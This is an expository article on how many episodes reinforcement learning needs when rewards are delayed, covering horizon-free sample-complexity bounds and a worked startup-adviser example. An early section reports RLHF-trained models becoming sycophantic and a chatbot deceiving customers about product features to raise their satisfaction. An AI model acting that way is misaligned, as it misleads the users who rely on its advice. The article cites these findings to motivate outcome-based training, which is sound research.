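# Sample complexity of reinforcement learning when rewards arrive months or years late

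## What is being counted: episodes, decisions and waiting time

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in games and robotics, where a computer can often start the next attempt as soon as the last one ends. Many results that people care about arrive much more slowly. A medical treatment or advice to a new business, for example, may take a year to prove its worth. Can a developer train a system on results that take a year to appear, and how many would the training need?

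The number of attempts hardly matters when they are easy to generate. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses the phrase "simulator omnipotence" for the usual position of researchers in the field, who can easily generate millions of attempts and are limited mainly by computing time. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, concentrate on two obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside a simulator: the agent often cannot interact much with the environment it will work in, and that environment may change enough to force a redesign. Slow results make both worse, because waiting a year for each result limits the number of attempts and gives the environment more time to change.

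### Why train on outcomes

AI researchers ask the question because of a weakness in how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The raters usually judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, so training can reward a model for looking good to them. One symptom is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often increases during training meant to improve behaviour, and proves that it will increase when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. One proposed check is to score an answer by its actual consequences.

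Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the broad case for that check. They contrast "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action looks good, with "grounded" rewards that come from the environment, such as pupils' exam results for a tutor or a user's sleep quality for a health assistant. They argue that relying on raters' approval also limits performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They want agents to pursue goals over months or years, but acknowledge that some feedback will be slow. Trials of new drugs, for example, still cannot be finished overnight, and Silver and Sutton think such waits may act as a natural brake on AI self-improvement. A grounded reward does not determine what goals the agent ends up with, and *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* strongly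 disagrees with their sketch of how users could steer these agents.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes and tests a narrower version of the proposal, in which evaluators see the outcome of a piece of advice before they rate it. In the main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The researchers measured both the customer's satisfaction and the customer's real benefit. Real benefit was −1 for a product that fails the stated requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price. Training a small open model on ratings given at the end of the conversation raised satisfaction but lowered real benefit to below zero. In one case, the trained model told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when none did. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised both measures.

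In that training, a larger language model played the customers and raters and simulated the outcomes, so no real people suffered the consequences of bad advice and there was no wait for outcomes. The result is good evidence that hindsight improves the ratings (a study with human participants supported this), but it does not show how many real outcomes the same improvement would require.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a language model to forecast real events, with rewards based on the outcomes. The forecasts don't affect the events, so one outcome can be used to score any number of different forecasts. Advice is harder to score because following it can change the outcome. If a firm follows advice to hire, nobody observes how it would have fared without hiring, so each firm provides a result only for the course it took.

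### The formal set-up

Theorists describe this kind of problem as a Markov decision process. It has S *states*, the situations the agent can be in, and A *actions*. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The *reward* for that step is drawn from a distribution R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. If P and R are also the same at every step, the process is time-homogeneous.

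An *episode* is one complete attempt, from a starting situation through a series of decisions to a result. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in it. A *policy*, π, is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, and it may depend on the step: with two decisions left, the best action may differ from the best action with ten left. The agent begins in state s₁. At each step h it takes the action a_h = π_h(s_h), receives the reward r_h and moves to s_{h+1}. The *return* is the sum of rewards over the episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. Luck affects any single return, so theorists judge a policy by its average:

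V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | π].

With H = 1 the problem becomes a contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and collects the reward, and its action does not affect later situations. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses this one-decision case as the baseline for measuring how difficult long horizons are.

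Finding the exact best policy, π\*, from a finite number of noisy results is generally too much to ask. The usual target is an *ε-optimal* policy, one whose average return is within ε of the best possible:

V(π) ≥ V(π\*) − ε.

If the best policy averages 0.6 and ε is 0.1, any policy that averages at least 0.5 is good enough. The *sample complexity* is the number of episodes a learner needs to find such a policy with high probability, usually written 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The theorems mostly give worst-case numbers, which are enough for every Markov decision process with S states, A actions and horizon H, so a particular problem may need fewer episodes.

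*Regret* measures something else, the reward lost while learning. If the learner uses policy π_k in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

[V(π\*) − V(π₁)] + [V(π\*) − V(π₂)] + … + [V(π\*) − V(π_K)].

Suppose the best policy averages 0.6 and the learner spends 1,000 episodes on policies that average 0.4 before it finds one that averages 0.55, which is within ε = 0.1 of the best. It has used 1,000 episodes and accumulated a regret of 200. Sample complexity counts a harmless trial the same as a ruinous one. It is therefore the right measure of how many outcomes the learner needs, but it poorly reflects how much the trials hurt the patients or firms who take part.

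### Four meanings of "long-term"

None of these definitions includes calendar time. People call a task long-term for several reasons, and only some of them enter the theorems. The task may involve many decisions, the number of which is the horizon. An episode may take a long time. The result may then be reported late, as when a firm closes its books in December and files accounts the following summer. And the agent may get a single score for the whole episode instead of one at each step, which is called outcome-only feedback.

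These quantities vary independently, as a few cases show. All but the wholesale business are invented for illustration.

| Case | Decisions (H) | Calendar length | Reporting lag | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dose of a drug, judged after a year | 1 | 1 year | weeks, for laboratory work | one, at the end |
| A computer game | thousands | 1 hour | none | one, at the end |
| A health app that decides twice a day whether to send a prompt | 180 | 90 days | none | one after each prompt |
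| A simulated wholesale business | 90 | 90 simulated days | none | one, at the end |

Choosing the drug dose is a contextual bandit problem, with a horizon of one, because it involves a single decision, even though the result takes a long time to arrive. The game has a very long horizon, but a computer can play thousands of rounds in the time the drug trial takes to produce one result. The health app runs for three months and provides new data to learn from every day.

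*Delay* is the time between an action and the feedback on it, and it depends on the last three columns together. With a single final score, feedback on an action arrives only after the rest of the episode and the wait for the report. With a score at each step, the delay can be short even in an episode that lasts for years. The usual unit of delay in theorems is the number of episodes that start in the meantime, so a one-year wait is a small delay for a clinic that treats ten patients a year and a large one for a website with a million visitors.

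The wholesale business comes from *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026). A language model runs the buying desk of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 simulated mornings and is graded only on the change in the business's value at the end. Some mistakes surface late. For example, in many of the test businesses, a restaurant that receives a short delivery cuts its orders over the following weeks. Of 16 leading models, only 3 earned more on average than a fixed buying rule that never adapts. Because the business was simulated, the difficulty lay in connecting decisions with later effects rather than in waiting for those effects. Bansal and colleagues scored 859 of these simulated quarters, or more than 200 years of trading. Each would have taken three months with a real wholesaler.

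The benchmark also shows that the horizon, H, depends partly on what is counted as a decision. The model makes 90 rounds of decisions, but it may issue up to 60 commands each morning. Counting every command as a decision would raise H from 90 to as much as 5,400 without changing anything about the business. So it matters a good deal whether, and how fast, the number of episodes a learner needs grows with H.

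### Putting rewards on one scale

Comparing horizons fairly requires adjusting for the scale of returns. Many papers let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, so the return over an episode of H steps can be anything from 0 to H. A long problem then looks harder than a short one partly because its returns can be larger.

The number of trials needed to estimate the average of a quantity with range B to within ε grows roughly as (B/ε)². For a task with twelve monthly rewards of up to 1 each, the total has a range of 12, and the formula gives 14,400 trials for a precision of 0.1. If all the rewards are divided by 12 and ε stays at 0.1, it gives 100. The task is the same, but the allowed error has risen from less than 1% of the possible total to 10%.

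The remedy is to use *normalised rewards*, scaled so that the total over an episode lies between 0 and 1, whatever the horizon. An ε of 0.1 then always means a tenth of the possible range. Wang and colleagues credit the argument for this convention to Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal, who posed the effect of the horizon as an open problem in 2018.

There are two ways to limit an episode's total reward to 1. The stricter condition caps the reward at each step at 1/H. The looser one requires only that no reward is negative and that the total never exceeds 1. A single score at the end of a year can be as high as 1, which only the looser condition allows. A theorem that assumes the stricter condition therefore does not cover a system that learns from one final result.

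### An adviser to new firms

Suppose a developer wants to train an adviser to new firms. Each month the adviser sees the firm in one of 10 states (S = 10), say five levels of cash combined with rising or falling sales. It recommends one of 5 actions (A = 5), such as hiring, cutting costs or leaving things alone. The only score comes after 12 monthly decisions (H = 12) and rates how well the firm has done from 0 to 1, so the adviser gets outcome-only feedback on a normalised scale. The developer will accept any policy within 0.1 of the best (ε = 0.1). If the score arrives as soon as the year ends, feedback on the first decision takes twelve months and feedback on the last takes one.

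An adviser built on a language model would read accounts, emails and market news, and it could meet far more than ten states, too many to list in practice. Using only ten makes the arithmetic easy to follow but leaves out most of what makes real firms differ.

Even so, it allows 5¹²⁰ policies, a number with 84 digits, because a policy picks one of 5 actions for each of the 10 states in each of the 12 months. Testing a single policy takes about 1/ε² = 100 firms, so the developer cannot test them all one by one. Any workable method has to learn about many policies from the same firms.

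Advising all 100 firms at once takes a year and advising them one after another takes a century, but the number of episodes is the same. Calendar time depends on how many firms the adviser can take on at once and how often it must wait for results before it can usefully change its policy.

The calculations below for this adviser omit constant factors and, unless stated otherwise, logarithms. For the test of a single policy at 95% confidence, a standard inequality gives about 185 firms with its constants included, compared with 100 from the simplified calculation. The figures are therefore only orders of magnitude. An answer of 5,000 means thousands of firms, and the difference between 5,000 and 8,000 is not meaningful.

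## How the number of episodes grows with the number of decisions

### One decision

With one decision per episode, learning comes down to comparing averages. Suppose a policy's scores have standard deviation σ. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has variance nσ² and their average has variance σ²/n. The typical error in the average is σ/√n, which shrinks to ε when

n = σ²/ε².

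Halving the error therefore takes four times as many episodes. The number of episodes also grows with the square of the scores' standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. If it were 0.1 for new firms, the same precision would take one twenty-fifth as many firms as it would at 0.5.

Suppose half of new firms survive on the usual advice and 55% would survive on better advice. A common trial design accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting the real one. Those choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of firms needed for each kind of advice is

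n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The trial needs about 3,120 firms in total. If the better advice raised the survival rate by only one percentage point, it would need about 78,000.

A learner can save some of these trials by dropping bad options early. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the square still remains. If an option is worse than the best by a gap Δ, the learner can rule it out only once the error in its average, about 1/√N after N tries, is well below Δ, which takes roughly 1/Δ² tries. The learner therefore drops clearly bad options quickly and spends nearly all its tries telling the good ones apart.

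Now suppose a developer has 10 fixed policies and wants one within 0.1 of the best of them, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of N scores between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by more than t:

P(error > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

The developer needs t = 0.05 because the winner's estimate could be 0.05 too high and the best policy's 0.05 too low, for a combined error of 0.1. Splitting the 5% risk equally among the 10 policies leaves 0.5% for each, so N = ln(400)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,200 episodes per policy and 12,000 in total.

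The number of policies appears only inside the logarithm. If the adviser could use each firm's result to score every policy, just as we can score any number of forecasts against one event, about 39,000 firms would be enough to compare all 5¹²⁰ policies. The adviser can't, because each firm shows the result of only one course of action.

The 1/ε² lower bound on the number of episodes holds however many decisions each episode contains. A method that works for every twelve-decision problem must also work when eleven of the decisions make no difference, and such a problem is equivalent to a one-decision problem, to which the bound already applies. The bound disappears only if the outcomes contain no noise.

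If each episode starts in one of S states and involves one of A actions, the learner has SA averages to estimate. Each takes about 1/ε² results, so the total is about SA/ε² episodes. An adviser that made one recommendation per firm, with 10 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, would need results from about 50 × 100 = 5,000 firms.

### A combination lock

With more decisions, the learner also has to reach the situations it needs to learn about. For example, a lock might have H steps with two possible actions at each step, only one of which is correct. The reward is 1 if all H actions are correct and 0 otherwise.

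An agent that acts at random opens the lock with probability 1/2^H in each episode, so it needs 2^H episodes on average, which is 4,096 for 12 steps and about 4.5 quadrillion for 52. With five actions per step, a 12-step lock takes about 244 million. Every episode before the first success scores 0, so until then the agent can't learn from its scores which actions are better.

An agent that can see its state needs far fewer episodes. Suppose the state shows how many steps have gone right so far, or that the lock has jammed. If the lock jams at the third step, the agent knows that its first two actions were correct and its third was wrong. In the next episode, it repeats the first two and changes the third. With two actions per step, each failure reveals the correct action for one more step, so the agent opens the lock within H + 1 episodes, or 13 for a 12-step lock. With five actions per step,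 it needs at most 4H + 1 episodes, or 49 for the same lock.

The reward still comes only at the end, so the saving comes entirely from observing the states and using them to plan. If the agent saw only whether the lock opened, even the best plan would need twice as many episodes for each added step.

Real processes are noisy, so one failure does not prove an action wrong. The usual remedy is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The agent rates each action by its estimated value plus a bonus that shrinks roughly as 1/√N after N tries. An action keeps a high rating if it has done well or has rarely been tried. The agent calculates these ratings backwards from the last step. A promising but rarely tried action at step 10 therefore raises the ratings of the earlier actions that lead to it, and the agent deliberately returns to that step to try it again.

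### The standard bound

For a process with a finite list of states and actions, theorists know how the number of episodes grows in the worst case. The agent observes its state, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities may differ from step to step. An ε-optimal policy then takes about

SAH³/ε²

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proved that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in general. The proof uses a family of problems designed to be hard, and its structure explains each H in the formula.

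The agent starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then moves through a branching set of states to one of many end points, where it takes one last action. That action leads to either a good state or a bad state, where the agent stays until the episode ends. Only the good state gives a reward, which is 1 per step from a fixed step onward. Even an agent that leaves as late as possible can reach the good state by that step, so leaving early brings no extra reward. Every combination of leaving time, end point and action gives a 50% chance of reaching the good state, except for one combination with a slightly higher chance.

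There are about SAH combinations of leaving time, end point and action, with the roughly H leaving times contributing one factor of H. Each episode tests only one combination. Since the good state gives reward for a period proportional to H, raising the chance of reaching it by p adds about pH to the expected reward. To get within ε of the best policy, the agent therefore has to detect a difference of about ε/H in that chance, which takes (H/ε)² episodes per combination by the argument for one decision. This contributes the other two factors of H, so the total across all combinations is about SAH³/ε² episodes.

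*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that an algorithm based on optimism achieves this rate. Its regret after K episodes is at most about √(SAH³K), so its average loss per episode is at most about √(SAH³/K), which falls to ε when K reaches SAH³/ε². A policy chosen at random from those used in the K episodes has about the same loss on average.

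Earlier algorithms had the same leading term, plus a second term that was larger when data were scarce. For UCBVI, an algorithm from 2017, Zhang and colleagues list an additional S²AH³/ε episodes. In the firm example, ε = 0.1 on the normalised scale corresponds to 1.2 when the reward each month can be up to 1, so the leading term is 60,000 episodes and the additional term is 720,000. Researchers call this additional term a *burn-in*, and it matters most when each batch of data takes a year to arrive.

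A developer can also use the same episodes for several definitions of success. For M reward functions, *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists bounds whose leading term is still SAH³/ε², multiplied only by a power of log M. The developer could therefore score each firm on survival, profit and jobs without a separate set of firms for each measure.

### Removing the effect of the reward scale

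Two of the three factors of H reflect the scale of the rewards. If each step can pay at most 1/H, so that the total cannot exceed 1, an error of ε on the new scale equals an error of εH on the old one. Substituting this into the standard bound gives

SAH³/(εH)² = SAH/ε².

The remaining factor of H comes from letting the process differ at every step. With 12 monthly steps, the agent then has 12 sets of transition probabilities to learn, and what it learns about March may be useless in April.

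In a time-homogeneous process, by contrast, the agent can pool its observations from every step, as *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in its analysis of this case. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues give a lower bound of SAH²/ε² for such processes on the original scale. On the normalised scale it becomes

SA/ε²,

with no H at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, point out that this is also the lower bound for a contextual bandit, the one-decision case.

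Applied to the firm example, the two normalised formulas give the following numbers of firms.

| Decisions in the year | Transitions differ by step: SAH/ε² | Transitions the same at every step: SA/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (monthly) | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| 52 (weekly) | 260,000 | 5,000 |
| 365 (daily) | 1,825,000 | 5,000 |

The 60,000 comes from 10 × 5 × 12 = 600 combinations of state, action and month, each of which needs about 100 results. If the month makes no difference, only 50 combinations remain.

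A developer can also get the larger figure by adding the calendar to the state. With 10 business conditions in each of 12 months, the adviser has 120 states, and SA/ε² gives 120 × 5 × 100 = 60,000. So the difference between the columns depends on whether the date changes what an action does. For a toy shop it surely does, since hiring in November has different effects from hiring in February. But the daily figure of 1,825,000 assumes that the shop's response on one day may not help predict its response on the next. That is hard to believe of any real firm, so most firms would fall between the columns.

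The 5,000 episodes are only the leading term of the upper bounds. The posterior-sampling analysis, which bounds regret averaged over a prior distribution of possible environments, has a further term that becomes SA(S + H)/ε episodes after normalisation. In the firm example, this term adds about 11,000 episodes for monthly decisions and 187,500 for daily ones. The horizon can therefore still matter a good deal at ε = 0.1, since this term becomes negligible relative to the leading one only as ε approaches zero.

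### What the figures leave open

The theorems establish growth rates much more firmly than actual numbers of episodes. The lower bound of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues includes a constant of 1/3,456 and holds only when ε is at most 1/24 of the maximum total reward, so it doesn't cover the firm example, where ε is 0.1. At ε = 0.04, for a problem of about the same size, the simplified formula gives 375,000 episodes, but the lower bound with its constant is only about 325.

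The upper bound is loose in the other direction because Zhang and colleagues' guarantee contains a logarithm raised to the fifth power. With the adviser's numbers, the logarithm is about 20, so the extra factor exceeds three million. Zhang and colleagues note that algorithms often do far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest. The simplified formulas still show what happens when a developer doubles the number of decisions or halves ε, but neither theorem establishes that the adviser needs 60,000 episodes.

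The number of states is a more serious difficulty. An adviser that took a firm's whole history into account could face a different state after every sequence of actions. If it chose one of five actions each month, there would be about 244 million possible states by the end of the year, even if chance played no part. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues observe that their lower bounds become exponential in H when the branching set of states is deep compared with the horizon. A large S can thus bring back the exponential growth that seemed absent from the formula.

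The standard response is to describe states by shared features, so that the agent can apply what it learns in one state to others. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports a bound of d³H⁴/ε² when a linear formula in d features describes the process exactly. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but it has a higher power of H, which Steier attributes to correlated errors among states that share features. On the normalised scale, ten features and 12 decisions would give about 14 million episodes, many more than the table needs for ten states. Features reduce the number of episodes when the full list of states would be enormous, provided the linear description is accurate. Steier warns that applying such a bound to arbitrary features from a deep neural network can create false confidence.

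### Processes without a fixed end

Some tasks, such as running a firm, have no natural last step. For these, theorists often weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The sum of the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), takes the place of the horizon. For example, if each step is a month, a γ of 11/12 gives an effective horizon of 12 months.

For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues cite a lower bound from 2012 of about

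SA/((1 − γ)³ε²).

The discounted bound counts time steps at which the agent follows a policy more than ε below the best, so its cube is not equivalent to the one in SAH³/ε², which counts episodes. The discounted bound is better compared with the time-homogeneous bound of SAH²/ε² episodes, which comes to SAH³/ε² steps because each episode contains H steps.

After normalisation, the discounted bound becomes SA/((1 − γ)ε²). With γ = 11/12 and the adviser's other numbers, it gives 60,000 monthly decisions, or 5,000 firm-years, which is as much experience as 5,000 year-long episodes.

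### Jiang and Agarwal's conjecture

Practitioners find tasks with many decisions very hard, yet the normalised, time-homogeneous bound has no H in its leading term. Jiang and Agarwal pointed out this mismatch in *Open Problem* (2018). They suspected that the assumptions behind the favourable bounds had hidden the difficulty, and asked whether a lower bound that grows with the horizon could be proved without those assumptions.

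The figures of 60,000 and 5,000 episodes assume that the reward at each step is at most 1/H. In *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and Yang (2021) recount Jiang and Agarwal's argument that a fair comparison of long and short tasks should limit only the total reward. The cap of 1/H rules out tasks that give the whole reward at a single step, such as the combination lock and the firm example, where the adviser gets one score a year. The lower bounds still hold if only the total is limited, because every problem that meets the cap also meets that limit, but the guarantees that this many episodes are enough do not automatically hold.

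The suspicion was reasonable given the evidence available in 2018. When Li and colleagues restate two leading bounds for time-homogeneous processes so that only the total reward is limited, the main term rises from SA/ε² to SAH²/ε². In the firm example, that is an increase from 5,000 episodes to 720,000, and with daily decisions the term exceeds 660 million. Even with the cap in place, those bounds had another term that grew at least in proportion to H.

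Later papers treat Jiang and Agarwal's question as a conjecture that the number of episodes must grow as some power of H, the number of decisions per episode, even when the numbers of states and actions are fixed and the total reward is at most 1. Wang and colleagues refuted the conjecture in 2020 with a method for which the number of episodes grows only as a power of log H.

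## Bounds that do not grow with the horizon

The number of episodes a learner needs may not grow with H, because longer episodes have two effects that can offset each other. The learner has more chances to go wrong, but it also sees more transitions between states. If the process works the same way at every step, each transition helps the learner predict what will happen at all the other steps. Jiang and Agarwal had expected the number of episodes to grow in proportion to H.

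### Why more decisions need not mean more episodes

A rough calculation shows how. Suppose the learner has observed N episodes of H steps, and the NH transitions divide evenly among the SA combinations of state and action. Each combination then has

n = NH/(SA)

observations.

At each step of an episode, luck raises or lowers the total reward the learner can expect. Let σ be the standard deviation of that change at a typical step. An estimate based on n observations is then off by about σ/√n, as with a single decision. In the worst case, the errors at all H steps have the same sign and add up to Hσ/√n.

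The limit on the total reward also limits σ. A total between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The chance changes at the H steps are uncorrelated and add up to the gap between the actual total and the expected one, so their variances add up to at most 1/4 as well. The average variance per step is therefore at most 1/(4H), and σ is at most about 1/(2√H). The error for the whole episode becomes

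H × 1/(2√H) × √(SA/(NH)) = ½√(SA/N),

and H has cancelled. The error falls to ε when N = SA/(4ε²), which grows in the same way as the lower bound of SA/ε².

Suppose the adviser to new firms switches from monthly to daily decisions. H rises about 30-fold, so the adviser can make errors at 30 times as many steps. But each firm also supplies 30 times as many transitions, which shrinks the error in each estimate by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. A firm's prospects also change less in a day than in a month, which shrinks the error by another factor of about 5.5. Together, these reductions offset the larger number of steps.

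The calculation leaves out the hardest parts of a proof. Some states are rare, and the learner has to learn how to reach them before it can collect data there. The learner also uses the same data to choose a policy and to judge it, which favours policies that were merely lucky. Researchers have dealt with these problems in several ways since 2020.

### Testing many policies on the same records

Even if a learner could score every policy on the same data, the number of episodes it needs would grow with the logarithm of the number of policies. There are A^(SH) policies, so this logarithm is SH log A, which is proportional to H.

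Wang and colleagues first shorten the list of candidate policies. They round all transition probabilities and rewards to a fine grid and keep one best policy for each possible rounded process. Any real process is close to one of these rounded processes, and the best policy for the rounded process is nearly the best for the real one. There are S²A transition probabilities, and the grid spacing only has to shrink as a power of 1/H, so the logarithm of the number of candidates is about S²A log(SH/ε), which grows with log H instead of H.

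The candidate list is shorter than the complete list of policies only when the horizon is long. In the firm example, with 12 monthly decisions, the logarithm of the number of policies is about 3,500 for the candidate list but only 193 for the complete list of 5¹²⁰, so the candidate list is far longer. The two logarithms are about equal at 365 decisions, and beyond that the candidate list is much shorter.

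Wang and colleagues test the candidate policies with a method called Online Trajectory Synthesis. The learner records, in order, what followed each action in each state. To simulate an episode, it looks up the action that a candidate policy would take in the starting state and uses the first unused record of that action in that state. The record gives a reward and the next state, and the learner repeats the procedure from there. A record from March can be used to simulate a step in October because the process is the same in both months. As long as the records do not run out, the simulated episode has the same probability distribution as a real one.

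The learner still sees the result of only one course of action per firm, but it can recombine the monthly records into courses that no firm followed. It therefore has much less need to try every policy on real firms.

Sometimes the records do run out. The learner estimates how often this would happen for a given candidate and ignores the problem if it would be rare. Otherwise it runs a real episode with that candidate. A candidate that often exhausts the records must visit some combination of state and action more often than earlier candidates did, so its real episodes fill a gap in the records. Wang and colleagues show that the learner has to fill such gaps few enough times to keep the total at about

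S⁵A⁴(log H)³/ε³

episodes, leaving out other logarithms. This was enough to refute the conjecture, which concerned only how the number grows with H. The formula gives about a trillion firms for the adviser, however, and the algorithm's running time is exponential.

### An efficient algorithm

*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) returns to optimism, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. Its algorithm, Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP), runs in polynomial time and needs far fewer episodes.

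An optimistic learner has to keep its ratings at or above the true values, or it may reject a good action. Because the learner works backwards from the last step, the right bonus for step h depends on the true values at step h + 1, which it does not know. Earlier algorithms estimated these values and enlarged the bonus to allow for errors in the estimates. Keeping the sum of these allowances below ε over H steps required estimates accurate to about ε/H, and the number of episodes needed for that accuracy grew at least in proportion to H.

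MVP avoids the allowance by using a bonus designed so that raising the ratings at step h + 1 never lowers a rating at step h. The bonus grows with the spread of the possible future values. Raising the lowest of these values narrows the spread, so with other constants the bonus could shrink by more than the average rises. Zhang and colleagues chose the constants to prevent this. As a result, if the ratings at step h + 1 are at or above the true values, so are the ratings at step h, and the learner needs no further correction.

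They then bound the total variance over an episode, which plays the same part as the 1/4 in the rough calculation. The values come from estimates, so the proof is more roundabout. It relates the variance of the values to that of their squares, then to that of their fourth powers, and so on for about log H rounds. The resulting bound, as Zhou and colleagues state it, is

(SA/ε² + S²A/ε) log H

episodes. In the firm example, both terms in the brackets equal 5,000. Multiplying their sum by the natural logarithm of H gives about 25,000 firms for monthly decisions, 40,000 for weekly decisions and 59,000 for daily ones.

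EULER, Zanette and Brunskill's 2019 algorithm, had already removed H from the main term while assuming a limit only on the total reward, but its second term grew as H to the power 1.5. Zhang and colleagues' formula for EULER gives about 76,000 firms for monthly decisions and 11 million for daily ones. MVP's bound doubles only when the number of decisions is squared, for example from 12 to 144.

### Removing the logarithm

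According to Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suspected that some power of log H was unavoidable. Li and colleagues disproved this in 2021 with a bound that does not depend on H.

They compare the probabilities of whole episodes instead of adding up errors step by step. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with probability 0.5, and 10,000 observations produce estimates of 0.505 and 0.495. In an episode that makes each transition 5,000 times, the first error multiplies the episode's estimated probability by 1.01⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, and the second multiplies it by 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²². The product is about 0.6, so the two errors almost cancel. This happens because the estimated probabilities must add up to 1, so if one is too high, another must be too low. Li and colleagues show that the same thing happens for nearly all the episodes that are likely to occur.

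To collect the observations, Li and colleagues use *stationary* policies, which follow the same rule at every step. There are only A^S of them, about 9.8 million in the firm example, regardless of how many decisions a year contains. They are good enough for exploring because if any policy visits a state-action pair f times on average, some stationary policy visits it at least f/exp(cS log S) times, for some constant c. A stationary policy may still be a poor final choice. In one example from Li and colleagues, the agent can stay in a state and collect a small reward at every step, or leave and collect a large reward once. The best policy stays until the last step and then leaves, which earns almost twice as much as any stationary policy can.

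The algorithm runs through every pair of stationary policies, using one to reach a combination and the other to return to it as often as possible. In the firm example, there are about 95 trillion pairs. The number of episodes is therefore exponential in the number of states, at (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵, where O(S) means some constant multiple of S. Exploration accounts for most of these episodes. If the learner could start in any state and restart at any time, S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches of H observations would be enough. But a developer cannot put a firm into a chosen state of distress.

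The first bound to be both free of H and polynomial in the number of states came from Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They traced log H in the analysis of MVP to two places. One was the series of squares and fourth powers, which they replaced with a direct inequality. The other was a sum over visits. An observation reduces the remaining uncertainty by less and less as visits accumulate, and the analysis has to add up

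1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ log n.

After K episodes, n can be as large as KH, which produces the log H term. But if the learner starts with m visits, the rest of the sum is only about log(n/m), so Zhang and colleagues spend the early episodes collecting observations of each combination. When a longer horizon allows more visits, it raises m and n together, and H cancels out of the ratio.

Zhang and colleagues' learner also uses one stationary policy to reach a state and another to return to it, but it chooses them based on what it has already observed. To compare episodes of different lengths, Li and colleagues relate the chance of reaching a state within some number of steps to the chance within several times that number, which loses a factor exponential in S. Zhang and colleagues compare two nearly equal lengths and lose a factor of at most S². Their bound is S⁹A³/ε² episodes, again leaving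 out logarithms of quantities other than H.

### How falling values replace the count of steps

In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues reduced the main term to SA/ε², which matches the lower bound. The difficulty was that the value of a state depends on how many steps remain, so the learner must use one set of estimated transition probabilities to predict H different lists of values, one for each step. Ensuring accuracy for all H lists normally adds a factor of log H to the bound, while ensuring accuracy for every possible list adds a factor of S instead.

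But the lists are closely related. When rewards are never negative and the process is the same at every step, having more time cannot reduce the best expected reward, because the learner could follow the shorter plan and then take any actions in the remaining time. So the value of each state never rises as the episode goes on.

Suppose the learner rounds every value down to a multiple of 0.1. The rounded value of one state can then fall at most 10 times during the episode, from 1 to 0. With 10 states, there can be at most 100 falls and therefore at most 101 different lists of values, however long the episode is. In general, S states and a grid with spacing g give at most 1 + S/g lists, and the proof has to cover that many lists instead of H.

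Simple rounding is too crude because it can create variance that the original values lacked. For example, it can push two values just above and just below a grid point a full grid step apart. Zhou and colleagues therefore round only the values far from the average and treat those near it separately. This raises the maximum number of lists to 4S/g², and they set g to 1/S². With 10 states, that allows up to 400,000 lists, so an adviser with 365 decisions would do better to check each step separately.

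The new algorithm also explores more efficiently. It sets aside a short stretch at the end of each episode and plans only for the steps before it. If the plan leads to a combination that the algorithm has not yet studied enough, the algorithm stops following the plan and uses the remaining time to explore. Setting this time aside sacrifices little reward because the last few steps of a long episode add little to the best total reward.

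### The bounds compared

The table evaluates each formula with the firm example's numbers. It includes an intermediate 2023 result by Shengshi Li and Lin Yang, which Zhou and colleagues list. The formulas omit constants and all logarithms except log H.

| Result | Number of episodes | Firms, 12 decisions | Firms, 365 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | SA/ε² | 5,000 | 5,000 |
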